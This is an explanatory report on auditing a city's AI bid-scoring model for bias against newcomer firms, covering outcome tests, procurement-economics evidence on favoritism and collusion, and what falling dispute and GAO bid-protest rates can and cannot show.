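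In New York, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, discrimination accounted for 4.2 points (62%) of this gap, and differences in the risk of misconduct accounted for the rest. The discrimination estimate fell by 0.7 points when Arnold and colleagues compared only defendants with similar criminal histories and charges, which suggests that part of the disparity arises through those factors. About 87% of judges treated Black defendants worse than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

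The method requires a good estimate of what a fully lenient judge would find, and a single well-defined objective. The law gives bail judges such an objective, but the city weighs several criteria. The city also has no lenient panels, because every contract has exactly one winner. It could use the method in a preliminary round where panels decide which firms may bid, if it assigned firms to panels at random and let the firms that passed do some work.

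When a single AI model makes every decision, auditors have no other decision-makers to compare it with, but they can still use past human decisions. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the random assignment of New York judges to build algorithms that predict misconduct. The method measures how an algorithm's inputs differ between people from different groups who would behave the same way, then removes those differences. The new algorithms eliminated the discrimination and predicted more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

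### When the decision-maker has other goals

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023) shows that an auditor with perfect knowledge of the marginal cases can still draw the wrong conclusion when the decision-maker cares about something the auditor doesn't measure.

Suppose the city also cares about price. A bid wins if its chance of on-time delivery plus its discount, both in percent, is at least 90. Every newcomer has a 70% chance of delivering on time, and every incumbent has an 80% chance. Discounts have the same distribution in both groups. The marginal newcomer therefore offers a 20% discount, and the marginal incumbent offers 10%. An auditor who looked only at delivery would see that newcomers had a 70% chance of delivering on time and incumbents 80%, and would conclude that the city favored newcomers, even though it applied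 the same rule to everyone.

If the city then raised the newcomers' total to 100, the marginal newcomer would have to offer a 30% discount but would still deliver on time 70% of the time. The auditor's figures would not change, despite the new discrimination. The unmeasured factor doesn't have to be more common in one group to cause this error. In the example, both groups offer the same range of discounts.

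The test is valid if the bar depends only on the decision-maker, the group and other things the auditor can observe and adjust for. The city's auditor should therefore compare marginal bids with similar prices and similar scores on every other criterion. Where cases are randomly assigned, this kind of assumption implies that the more applicants a decision-maker accepts, the weaker the marginal ones should be, and the auditor can check whether they are.

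Canay and colleagues aim part of their criticism at an earlier study of bail judges by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), whose model allowed judges to weigh a defendant's job or children as well as the risk of misconduct. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang responded by redefining bias. Their new definition compares the standards judges apply to each group's marginal defendants, even if those defendants differ in other ways. By that definition, the city in the example would be biased toward newcomers even though it applies one rule to everyone.

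The later New York study avoids the problem by testing whether people with the same potential for misconduct receive the same treatment, whatever the reason. Canay and colleagues object that this test alone can't distinguish prejudice from mistaken predictions or other goals, which call for different remedies. The broader measure is still useful to an auditor who has to decide whether newcomers with good bids lose more often, and the auditor can look for the cause afterwards.

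Consumer lending is one of the better settings for an outcome test, because lenders have a clear financial goal and detailed records. Dobbie and colleagues (2021) model a loan officer who approves an application if its expected short-run profit exceeds a fixed threshold. Canay and colleagues consider this a reasonable description of the job. The choice of outcome still matters. If one group's loans become profitable only after several years, an officer whose bonus depends on this year's profit may reject good long-term customers from that group, and an audit based on this year's profit would not detect this.

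### When the outcome itself is biased

In the examples so far, the city's delivery records were accurate. Suppose newcomers face an 80% bar and incumbents a 70% bar, but inspectors wrongly record one in eight of the newcomers' on-time jobs as late. The marginal newcomers' recorded on-time rate falls from 80% to 70%, the same as the marginal incumbents' rate, so the auditor finds no discrimination.

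A model trained on those records would produce this result by itself. It would require a recorded on-time rate of 70% from everyone, which newcomers could reach only with a true rate of 80%. The model and the audit would share this error, so more data from the same inspectors wouldn't expose it. The outcome can also reflect how the agency treats its contractors. For example, incumbents may finish sooner because the agency pays their invoices faster.

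InstaJob has a version of this problem, since its definition of a good outcome includes attention from recruiters. If recruiters overlook qualified women, an algorithm that predicts their behavior accurately will send women fewer notifications and still pass the test. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this because they want to measure only the bias that the algorithm adds. Their approach makes sense for deciding whether to change the algorithm or the recruiters' behavior, but women who miss notifications are worse off whichever one is the source of the bias.

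Academic publishing shows how the direction of a bias in the outcome affects what an auditor can conclude. Card and colleagues (2020) used citations to check whether economics journals set a higher bar for women. According to the summary in *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), women's papers received about a quarter more citations than similar papers by men that referees had rated equally. If researchers tend to overlook women's work when choosing what to cite, the true difference in quality would be even larger, so the bias would strengthen the finding. Other objections remain, since the study compared average citations and editors may have had goals the researchers couldn't observe. A larger audit of 145 journals found no comparable penalty for women in how journals handled manuscripts.

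Ibrahim and colleagues faced the opposite problem in their study of ICLR, the machine-learning conference. They examined 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, whose reviewer scores were close to the level at which half of papers are accepted. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted slightly less often than others with the same scores, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. Neither gap passed a stricter statistical check for chance, but a 2.8-point gap among the 2026 submissions did.

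ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so Ibrahim and colleagues could track what happened to rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which is impossible in most audits. If less prestigious authors faced a higher bar, their papers should do better than other authors' papers among both the accepted and the rejected submissions. The researchers chose five outcomes in advance, including citations and where rejected papers eventually appeared, and ran 27 tests covering prestige, country and gender. None showed the combination of lower acceptance and better outcomes that would indicate a higher bar.

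The citation results for prestige pointed the other way, with papers from less prestigious institutions receiving fewer citations whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them. But famous institutions attract citations partly because they are famous. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely the authors' earlier work had been cited, but they acknowledge that prestige could still have hidden a higher bar for less prestigious institutions. That possibility makes the result less reassuring, whereas a citation bias against women would have strengthened the finding about women in economics.

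The gap in acceptance was also much larger for papers posted online before the decision, whose authors were easy to identify (3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the rest). The officials who made the final decisions may have treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If they judged that sign accurately, no outcome test would detect that they had used it, even though ICLR's rules on anonymous review exist to prevent its use.

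The results by country show why Ibrahim and colleagues required two kinds of evidence. Accepted papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries received more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, which would count as a sign of discrimination in an ordinary outcome test. But papers from those countries were also slightly more likely to be accepted, so the researchers did not conclude that these papers had been held to a higher standard.

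The city could follow its losing bidders in a similar way, by checking how they performed on comparable jobs for neighboring cities. Different inspectors would have written those records, which would help expose a bias among the city's own inspectors. The records would cover only firms that another city had hired. Ibrahim and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because they could trace only about 70% of the rejected papers.

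## What procurement economics measures after the award

Records from neighboring cities could show how some losing bidders performed, but not whether the city paid too much or discouraged other firms from bidding. Procurement economists study both. They don't know which firm deserved each contract, so for years they have looked for favoritism by officials through its effects on prices, later contract changes and the number of firms that compete.

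Procurement economists developed these methods for human buyers. None of the main studies tested an AI scorer in use, so the city's auditor can use their designs but not their numerical estimates.

### Seven measures and their innocent explanations

| Measure | What favoritism toward incumbents could do | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to a reference price | Raise it, because favored firms needn't bid low | Better quality, harder jobs or an outdated reference price |
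| Cost overruns | Raise them, if officials readily approve extra payments | Bad ground, or a bid that was too low |
| Delay | Lengthen it, because favored firms expect to win again anyway | Late permits, or changes the city asked for |
| Renegotiation | Make it more common, on terms that suit the firm | A job that nobody could specify fully in advance |
| Number of bidders | Lower it, because other firms expect to lose | Few qualified firms, or plenty of work elsewhere |
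| Single-bid contracts | Make them more common | Urgent or highly specialized work |
| Entry by new firms | Reduce it | Large contracts, slow payment or heavy paperwork |

The reference price is often the buyer's own estimate. If the city expects a job to cost $500,000 and awards it for $470,000, the ratio of price to estimate is 0.94. An official who wants to help an expensive firm can write a generous estimate, so the auditor should check who wrote it and when.

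Overruns mean little without the award price. Suppose an incumbent wins a job at $500,000 and finishes it for $510,000, while a newcomer wins a similar job at $450,000 and finishes it for $520,000. The newcomer looks better on award price and much worse on overruns (16% against 2%), but the city paid it only 2% more in total.

Measures based on bidders are easier to collect but just as ambiguous. In the European Union, the share of larger contracts that attracted a single bid rose from about 23.5% in 2011 to over 40% in 2021, according to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). Favoritism or collusion could contribute to this rise, but so could a shortage of suppliers or badly designed contracts. In Italian data that the OECD cites, the number of bidders and the type of procedure predicted wrongdoing poorly on their own, but better when combined with other information,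 such as subcontracting patterns and whether the work was geographically concentrated.

The OECD returned to the subject in an October 2026 report on competition in public procurement, which Nordqvist (2026) summarizes in *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers*. According to Nordqvist, small firms may stay away because a contract is too large, because the technical requirements happen to suit an existing product, or because they would have to pay their workers long before the government paid them. Nordqvist also notes that asking for an unnecessarily narrow track record can exclude capable firms without improving delivery. A city with such a requirement would attract few newcomers even if its scorer were fair.

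The auditor needs to track entry because a biased scorer can look fair once discouraged firms stop bidding. Suppose that next year newcomers submit 500 of the 2,000 bids, because those with weaker bids have given up, and win 110 contracts. Their selection rate rises from 15% to 22%, which is higher than the incumbents' 19.3% (290 contracts from 1,500 bids), even though newcomers win ten fewer contracts than before.

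### Separating favoritism from incompetence

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, distinguish two kinds of waste that can lead a buyer to overpay. Active waste benefits the official, as a bribe does, while passive waste comes from inattention or red tape and benefits nobody.

A study of Consip, a central purchasing agency that Italy set up in 2000, separated active waste, where officials overpay in return for bribes, from passive waste, where they overpay through inefficiency. Consip negotiated prices for ordinary goods such as laptops and paper, and in practice public bodies could usually choose whether to buy through it. An official who took bribes from a supplier would lose them by switching to Consip, but a merely inefficient official would have no such reason to avoid it. If the bodies that normally overpaid were also keen to use Consip,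 their high prices were more likely to be passive waste.

*Active and passive waste in government spending* covers 6,068 purchases of 21 types of goods by 208 public bodies. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent goods. In the paper's 2008 version, the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies. But Bandiera and colleagues estimated that 83% of the waste was passive, so a high price by itself is weak evidence of favoritism.

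The auditor could adapt the idea by letting each city department choose whether to use a version of the scorer that hides company names. A department that used the old version only for convenience would have little reason to refuse. A refusal would justify some questions but wouldn't prove favoritism, just as an Italian body might have avoided Consip because Consip's products didn't meet its needs.

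### What favoritism toward connected firms costs

Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues (2024) found that politically connected firms in Bulgaria are 18% to 32% more likely to win public contracts. This could reflect favoritism, but well-run firms might also attract politicians to their boards, so economists look at what the government gets for its money as well as at who wins.

In *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Baránek and Titl (2024) matched Czech contracts to the political affiliations of firms' representatives. Favoritism toward connected firms raised prices by 6% of the estimated cost, with no gain in quality. The effect was smaller where the EU co-funded the project and a higher level of government supervised it. Across all Czech procurement, they put the added cost at 0.36%, which is lower because it includes contracts that favoritism didn't affect.

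The finding about quality matters because a firm that charges 6% more might build roads that last longer. Naked Capitalism's *Politicians on Corporate Boards and the Cost of Public Procurement* (2024) describes how researchers used the short descriptions and dates of later contracts to work out how often each construction project needed repairs and what the repairs cost. The city's auditor could do the same for roads and buildings. Repairs take years to accumulate, but the people who order them may have had nothing to do with the original award.

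Another Czech study, *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts* (Titl and Geys, 2019), found that companies that donated to political parties faced less competition in open procedures and tended to win with bids further above the estimated cost. The two patterns together are better evidence of favoritism than either alone, though a firm in a specialized line of work might also have few rivals and charge more without help from officials.

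### Conflicting evidence on discretion

Officials with more freedom to choose can favor their friends, but they can also avoid firms they know do bad work. Studies disagree about which effect is stronger.

In 2011, Hungary let public buyers skip open auctions for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints (about $90,000) and instead invite at least three firms of their choice. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, compared contracts on either side of this threshold. Just below it, prices were 9% higher relative to the estimate, and the winning firms were about 32% less productive.

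But the contracts on either side of the threshold weren't comparable. Buyers set the estimates themselves, and after the reform an unusual number of contracts fell just below 25 million forints. The buyers who lowered their estimates to avoid an auction may have been more corrupt or less competent to begin with. When Szucs corrected for this using pre-reform data, discretion raised prices by 8% and lowered the winners' productivity by 12%. A second model gave 6% and 10%. The corrected effect on productivity was less than half the simple difference at the threshold. The published version, Szucs (2024), *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, also finds higher prices and less productive winners, and reports that discretion helps firms connected to the governing party.

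*The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works on either side of a similar threshold. Buyers with more discretion were more likely to choose the same firm repeatedly, but the outcomes were no worse and may have been better. The result held when the researchers accounted for local corruption and court efficiency.

The type of purchase may explain part of the disagreement. Szucs excluded construction, where it can be hard to specify good work in a contract and a buyer may benefit from rehiring a reliable builder. This can't be the whole explanation, because Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied construction contracts in the Czech Republic and found that limiting discretion lowered prices. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues report in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian buyers also adjust contract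 values to stay below thresholds, so simple comparisons there need the same caution as in Hungary.

So repeated wins by incumbents could reflect either favoritism or the city's good experience with their work. An AI scorer also doesn't remove officials' discretion, since they may still write the criteria, estimate the contract's value and decide which contracts the model scores.

### The price of a hidden preference

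Some governments openly favor certain bidders, which lets economists measure what a preference costs. Marion (2007), in *Are Bid Preferences Benign?*, studied highway contracts in California. The state gave small businesses a 5% preference on projects that used only state money, so a small firm bidding $1.04 million could beat a large firm bidding $1 million. Projects with federal money had no preference. Procurement costs were 3.8% higher on the projects with the preference, and Marion attributed the increase to reduced participation by lower-cost large firms.

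If the city's scorer favors incumbents, it acts like an unannounced preference, and the auditor can express the size of that preference in money. Suppose a bid loses one point for each 1% its price is above the lowest bid. If the model unfairly takes two points off every newcomer's score, a newcomer has to bid about 2% less to compensate, which is $10,000 on a $500,000 job.

The cost to the city could be more or less than 2%. When an incumbent would have won anyway, the penalty changes nothing on that contract. But if newcomers notice that they keep losing and stop bidding, incumbents face fewer rivals and can charge more on every job. The California result suggests that this indirect effect can be large.

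### Comparing near-tied bids

When one bid scores 81.2 and another 81.0, tiny differences decide which comes first. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, use similarly close bids to look for cartels in auctions where the lowest price wins. Cartel members often take turns winning, or leave each contract to the firm that already holds it. Both patterns can also arise without collusion, because a firm with idle crews can afford to bid low and the current contractor may know the job best.

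Those explanations don't work when the two lowest bids are almost equal. Honest competitors can't see each other's bids, so they can't arrange to win narrowly. Firms that barely won should have about as much other work as firms that barely lost, and be about as likely to hold the existing contract. A clear difference suggests that the bidders agreed on the winner beforehand. Kawai and colleagues applied this test to school milk auctions in Ohio and municipal contracts in Japan.

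The city can look at the 60 contracts a year in which the top two bids are too close to separate. Suppose 40 of these are between a newcomer and an incumbent, and incumbents win 27 of them. If chance decided each one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The auditor should then find out who could change the scores after seeing them. An official might have added half a point to some incumbents' scores, and those changes should appear in the software's log.

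The model could still be biased if newcomers and incumbents each won about half of the near-ties. If it took two points off every newcomer's score, a newcomer that deserved 83 would receive 81 and tie with an incumbent that deserved 81. The scores already include the penalty, so each group would still win about half of the near-ties. This test can detect people interfering near the cutoff, but not a bias throughout the scores.

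To look for that bias, the auditor has to match bids on something the model didn't produce, such as price and a checklist staff complete by hand. If the model prefers the incumbent in 35 of 50 matched pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation. The incumbents may still have written better proposals, so the auditor would need to read the proposals or have a panel score them with the bidders' names removed.

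If the near-ties split evenly, an auditor can also use them to estimate how losing affects a firm. Over three years, 60 newcomers would narrowly beat an incumbent and 60 would narrowly lose to one. Suppose 45 of the winners (75%) bid again the following year, but only 27 of the losers (45%). The 95% confidence interval for this 30-point difference runs from about 13 to 47 points, so losing probably discourages newcomers. A scorer that wrongly rejects them would then also reduce the number who bid in later years.

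### Comparing agencies before and after adoption

Newcomers submit 40% of the city's bids now that the model does the scoring. Suppose they submitted 48% in the year before. Over the same period, their share fell from 48% to 46% at similar agencies that didn't adopt a model. The auditor subtracts one change from the other:

(40 − 48) − (46 − 48) = −6 percentage points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the model, the city's share would also have fallen by two points. If that is right, adopting the model led to about 120 fewer newcomers' bids out of 2,000.

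Several other things could explain the gap:

- The agency may have changed something else in the same year, for example by requiring more insurance or combining small jobs into larger contracts.
- The agency may have adopted the model because it had received an unusual flood of newcomers' bids. The share would then probably have fallen the next year anyway.
- Incumbents may have bid more. If newcomers submitted 800 bids in both years while incumbents went from 867 to 1,200, the newcomers' share would fall from 48% to 40% although no newcomer had left.
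- Some newcomers may have succeeded. A firm that wins its first city contract counts as an incumbent the next year, so an agency that treats newcomers well can lose them from the statistics faster than one that rejects them.

Counting bids as well as shares would expose the third problem. For the fourth, the auditor can keep using the label each firm had in the year before adoption, or count only firms that have never bid before.

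The auditor should also check the trend over several earlier years. If the city's share had already been falling by two points a year relative to the other agencies, about two points of the six-point drop would probably have occurred even without the model.

Such a comparison is less precise than the number of bids suggests. Treating the 2,000 bids as independent gives a margin of only about three points either way for the city's own change, but a single firm may submit dozens of bids, and every agency's results fluctuate on their own. A better check is to calculate the same change for each comparison agency and see where the city ranks. With ten comparison agencies, the city would have the largest fall of the eleven about one time in 11 by chance alone. Reducing this to one time in 20 takes at least 19 comparison agencies, which is another reason for cities that use the same product to pool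 their data.

The city's decision may also affect the comparison agencies. Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) found in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* that after Consip entered a market in Italy, prices fell by 22% even for public bodies that bought on their own. This seems to be mainly because buyers could see what Consip had paid. Bandiera and colleagues had used those independent purchases as the benchmark for their estimate that buying through Consip saved 28%. Adjusting for the fall in the benchmark raised the estimate to 37%, and then controlling for the brand of each product reduced it to 20%.

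Newcomers that stop bidding to the city might bid to a neighboring agency instead. Suppose the only comparison is one neighbor with 2,000 bids, 920 of them from newcomers, and that 60 of those 920 come from firms that have stopped bidding to the city. Without those 60 bids, the neighbor's newcomer share would be 44.3% instead of 46%, and the relative fall would be 4.3 points instead of six.

An agency that hasn't yet adopted a model can make the comparison much stronger by introducing it for different types of contract at different times. Consip entered different markets at different times, which let Lotti and colleagues compare goods it already covered with goods it didn't yet cover. The city could introduce the model for software contracts first and for road repairs a year later, preferably choosing the order by lot. The auditor could then compare prices, overruns and delays, as well as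 entry, between the two types of contract within one agency.

A fall in bidding doesn't prove that the model is unfair, even if the model caused it. Newcomers may stay away because they distrust AI, and a biased model may not discourage anyone if nobody suspects the bias. The auditor should therefore ask firms why they stopped bidding.

### Why low bids lead to overruns

A firm that wins with a very low bid has little money to spare if asphalt becomes more expensive. *The Costs and Benefits of Mediocrity* (Stähler and Tulli, 2026) models this problem with bidders who know that costs may rise after the award. Efficient firms can absorb the loss and finish the job, while less efficient ones expect to abandon it if it becomes unprofitable. Strong price competition lowers bids but leaves fewer firms able to finish when costs rise.

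Italy has tried to soften the competition. When few firms bid, the lowest price wins, but when many do, the winner depends on how each bid compares with the average. In the model, relying more on the average makes more firms willing to complete the work, but it also raises prices. When Stähler and Tulli simulated a system like Italy's, the improvement in completion was too small to offset the extra cost. Two decades earlier, Albano, Bianchi and Spagnolo had called the theoretical support for such rules "shaky" in *Bid Average Methods in Procurement* (2006).

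These results are theoretical, but they affect how the auditor should interpret overruns. If the city's model gives more weight to price than the old panels did, overruns may rise for everyone without any change in fairness. A hidden penalty on newcomers could also make them look unreliable. If they have to bid 2% less than incumbents to win, they have 2% less to spend when something goes wrong, and more of their contracts may run over budget. The agency could then cite those overruns as a reason to keep the penalty.

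### Bids that were never meant to win

Cartels can distort nearly every number in the audit, including the selection rates. Members often submit "cover" bids, which they set too high so that the chosen firm wins and the competition looks real. Excluding these bids can move the newcomers' impact ratio in either direction, even if the scorer made no mistakes. If 300 of the incumbents' 1,200 bids were cover bids, incumbents would have won 280 of 900 genuine bids, or 31%, and the ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.48. If 100 of the newcomers' 800 bids were cover bids instead, newcomers would have won 17% of their genuine bids, and the ratio would rise to 0.73.

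Halvorson (2026) explains in *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* that oversight staff rarely catch collusion because they check one contract at a time, while collusion appears only across many contracts, firms and years. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general used data the government already had to examine a set of highway contracts, and found that at least one in three showed signs of cover bidding, which had cost about $1.19 billion.

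Halvorson recommends screening for collusion by looking at price patterns, each firm's wins and losses over time, and which firms keep bidding together. These screens help investigators decide where to look but don't prove collusion. The auditor should run them before interpreting the selection rates, then recalculate the rates without the suspicious bids.

The number of bidders is a poor substitute for such screens. In Hungary, contracts linked to cartel cases were less likely than others to have more than three bids, according to Tóth (2023). However, cover bids raise the number, so the city's steady five bids per contract don't prove competition.

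Publishing the audit data could help a cartel. The OECD notes that openness deters corruption but can let cartel members check whether the others have kept to their agreement. The city could publish selection rates and prices by group and share each firm's bids and scores only with the auditor.

### Unequal inspection

A group can also look worse because inspectors visit it more often. Suppose 20% of jobs have a serious defect, whoever does the work. If inspectors visit every newcomer's site but only half of the incumbents' sites, chosen at random, the city will record defects on 20% of newcomers' jobs and 10% of incumbents' jobs. Dividing the defects by the number of jobs inspected removes the difference. This doesn't work if inspectors visit incumbents only after a complaint, because those sites are likely to be worse than average. The auditor could instead pick completed jobs from both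 groups at random and have one team inspect them all.

### Value for money and equal treatment

A city can get good value from a scorer that treats newcomers unfairly. In the 40 near-ties between a newcomer and an incumbent, the bids are about equally good, so if the model always chose the incumbent, the city would pay roughly the same prices and get roughly the same work, at least until newcomers stopped bidding. But newcomers would win about 20 fewer contracts a year than if chance decided the ties, and the agency and the newcomers' association agreed that a loss of 20 would be serious.

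## What a falling dispute rate shows

The agency may answer the newcomers' association by pointing to a fall in disputes. The city's losing bidders filed 80 disputes (formal challenges such as appeals, complaints and bid protests) in the year before the model was introduced, and 40 in its first year of use. The agency upheld half of the disputes in each year, so the uphold rate, the share of disputes that end in some correction for the person who filed, stayed at 50%. The agency concludes that the model makes half as many mistakes as the old panels did.

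That may be true, but losing bidders would also file fewer disputes if errors became harder to notice or more expensive to challenge. The agency's two figures can't rule this out.

### From an error to a dispute

The number of disputes depends on how many applicants lose, how many of those decisions are wrong, and how often each kind of decision leads to a challenge:

disputes = *D* × [*e* × *q*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *q*₀]

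Here *D* is the number of adverse decisions and *e* is the share of them that contain an error. A wrong decision leads to a dispute with probability *q*₁, and a correct one with probability *q*₀. Each *q* is the product of four chances: that the applicant suspects an error, can afford to file, expects to gain enough to make filing worthwhile, and meets the filing rules, such as deadlines.

The random review described earlier gave an estimate of 144 serious errors among the city's 1,600 losing bids. Suppose 60% of the affected firms notice (86 firms), half of those can spare the money and staff time (43), 60% of those think they can win (26), and 77% of those file correctly and on time (20). The 20 successful disputes then represent 14% of the errors. The 20 unsuccessful disputes come from the other 1,456 losing bids, so *q*₀ is only 1.4%.

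Halving any one of the four chances would halve the number of successful disputes without changing any scores. A shorter rejection letter or a shorter deadline could do this. *D* can also change, because a firm that stops bidding has no decision to dispute.

The agency's figures therefore fit very different histories. In each row below, successful disputes fall from 40 to 20.

| What happened | Errors before | Errors now | Errors successfully disputed before | Errors successfully disputed now |
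|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring improved | 288 | 144 | 14% | 14% |
| Challenging became harder | 144 | 144 | 28% | 14% |
| Scoring got worse and challenging became much harder | 72 | 144 | 56% | 14% |

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls the steps before a dispute naming, blaming and claiming. A person first recognizes an experience as harmful, then holds someone responsible, then asks that person or organization for a remedy. The paper defines a dispute as a claim that the other side has rejected, even if only in part or by stalling. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years used to take trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only after workers stopped seeing this as normal.

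Only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes, and Felstiner and colleagues report that most drop out early. They suspect that naming matters most. Kritzer, building on their work, calls the first obstacle to a lawsuit the "recognition barrier".

A bidder whose safety plan the model overlooked can't learn of the error from a rejection letter that gives only a total score. Assigning blame may also be harder, because a firm that doesn't know a model scored its bid may conclude that it wrote a poor proposal.

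The early stages also affect who benefits from reform. Felstiner and colleagues warn that measures such as waiving court costs can widen inequality, because they help people who have already recognized an injury and decided to pursue it. If incumbents know from experience how the city normally scores a safety plan and newcomers don't, abolishing a filing fee might mostly add disputes from incumbents.

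### Why a steady uphold rate says little

The uphold rate can stay the same even if valid disputes have become harder to file, because a higher fee or a shorter deadline discourages firms with good and bad cases alike. The rate would fall if the obstacles affected only firms with good cases. The agency therefore couldn't use a steady rate to show that valid disputes are still as easy to file.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein described a more general problem in 1984. People tend to settle a case when both sides expect the same result, since a trial would only add costs. The cases that reach trial are therefore disproportionately those in which the two sides disagree about who will win, and many of these are close. If the law becomes more favorable to plaintiffs, both sides adjust their expectations and settle a different set of cases, so the share of trials that plaintiffs win may barely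 change.

In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee consider the most enduring contribution of Priest and Klein's article to be the idea that litigated cases are not a random sample of all disputes. They write that this idea holds under nearly all models of litigation and has a large body of evidence behind it. Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of trials whatever the legal standard, but according to Klerman and Lee, most other models don't support that prediction. The city's rate of exactly half is therefore not a sign that anything is working normally.

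Suppose the model's errors doubled from 144 to 288, and all the extra errors were obvious, such as a missed page. If the agency corrected these as soon as a firm telephoned, it could still receive 40 formal disputes and uphold 20. Conversely, an agency that stopped correcting errors by telephone would receive more disputes and probably uphold more of them, even if the model hadn't changed. The auditor should ask for a log of informal corrections as well as the list of disputes.

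### Ten years of US bid protests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) hears bid protests against federal agencies. The number of cases it received fell 40%, from 2,789 in fiscal 2016 to 1,688 in fiscal 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025). About half of protesters still get some relief. *Bid Protests* (Patton, 2025) gives a ten-year average of 48.5%, and the rate for fiscal 2025 was 52%.

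Very little of that relief comes from a ruling. GAO (2025) reports 380 decisions on the merits in fiscal 2025, of which 53 (14%) went in the protester's favor. In most of the other successful cases, the agency changed course voluntarily before GAO decided. If the 52% applies to all 1,737 cases that GAO closed, about 900 brought relief, only 6% of them through a ruling.

Agencies don't have to explain why they back down. Some have found a mistake, but others may want to avoid a delay, because a protest filed on time normally stops the contract until GAO decides. So the fact that half of protests bring relief does not mean that half of the protested awards were wrong.

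The decline also ended earlier than the ten-year comparison suggests. Crowell & Moring's *2024 GAO Bid Protest Report Shows Notable Decrease in Merit Decisions* (2024) shows that filings had dropped to 2,149 by fiscal 2020, and they fell to 1,658 by fiscal 2022. Fiscal 2025 was therefore not the lowest year of the decade, contrary to Washington Technology's headline. Fiscal 2022 ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so today's AI evaluation tools can't explain the decline.

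| Fiscal year | Cases filed at GAO | Share of merits decisions sustained | Share with some relief | Protests filed at the Court of Federal Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,658 | 13% | 51% | 123 |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 31% | 57% | 169 |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 16% | 52% | 266 |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 14% | 52% | 234 |

Washington Technology attributes the 2023 jump in filings to a single contract, CIO-SP4. GAO sustained 188 protests that year, about three times as many as in the year before or after. CIO-SP4 probably explains that increase too, so one badly run competition can apparently double a national uphold rate.

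An agency that awards fewer contracts gives bidders fewer decisions to protest. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) gives this as the likely reason for the latest drop in protests, since the government cut back sharply on new contracts in early 2025. But filings fell by only 115 that year, about a tenth of the decline since 2016. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* (2025) suggests a similar but slower cause, with agencies combining small contracts into larger ones and the number of contractors shrinking.

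Testing this requires protests per award over the whole decade, with awards counted the same way throughout. The published rates don't provide that. GAO (2025) reports that bidders protested 2,301 of 143,503 defense procurements from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or 1.6%. An earlier RAND study put the rate below 0.3% for fiscal 2008 to 2016. The two rates aren't comparable because GAO's leaves out orders placed under existing contracts, which makes its denominator much smaller. Comparing them directly would suggest that protests became at least five times as common during a period when filings fell.

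Bidders can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and SmallGovCon thinks the growth in lawsuits there partly explains GAO's decline. The court's *Statistical Report for the Fiscal Year October 1, 2024* records 234 protests in fiscal 2025. Even if all of those would otherwise have gone to GAO, and the court had received none in 2016, the shift would account for only 21% of the fall. The court and GAO both received fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, so a move to the court can't explain the most recent drop.

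GAO introduced a $350 filing fee in May 2018 and raised it to $500 for fiscal 2025. The fee is small compared with a lawyer's bill, though it may deter people who would have filed without a lawyer. A change in the minimum order size probably mattered more. In December 2016, Congress raised the minimum value at which a bidder could protest a defense task order, an individual job under a larger contract, from $10 million to $25 million, and later to $35 million. A bidder who loses a $20 million defense order because of a scoring error can no longer protest to GAO, even though the error is just as serious as before.

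The amount at stake seems to affect whether firms file. Bidders protested 2.1% of defense procurements worth $5 million to $10 million, but 7.4% of those worth more than $1 billion. Larger contracts may also involve more complicated evaluations with more mistakes, so the amount at stake may not explain the whole difference.

A dispute rate may fall because losing parties get better explanations. Since 2018, the Defense Department has had to give many losing bidders an enhanced debriefing, which explains its decision more fully. It must answer their follow-up questions and, for certain contracts, give them a redacted copy of the document explaining the choice of winner. GAO notes that some firms protest mainly to find out why they lost, so a good debriefing could make their protests unnecessary.

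This explanation has some support. Between fiscal 2018 and 2024, defense protests fell from 1,316 to 796, or 40%. GAO compares this with a 31% fall in all protests, but that total includes defense protests. Other protests fell from 1,291 to 1,007, or 22%. If defense protests had also fallen by 22%, there would have been about 230 more in 2024. The filing fee applied to both groups, and the increase to $25 million came before the period began. A change in the number or type of defense contracts could still explain some of the difference.

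Better explanations should mainly prevent protests that would have failed, so the share of protests that bring relief should rise, but it has risen only slightly. If 48.5% of the 2016 cases brought relief, the number of successful cases fell from about 1,350 to about 880, and unsuccessful ones fell from about 1,440 to about 810. Explanations could account for some of the fall in unsuccessful cases, but the fall in successful ones must have another cause.

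Agencies may have made fewer mistakes in their award decisions. But nobody can confirm this from the protest statistics, because they don't include errors in awards that no one protested. GAO considers the reasons for the decline unclear.

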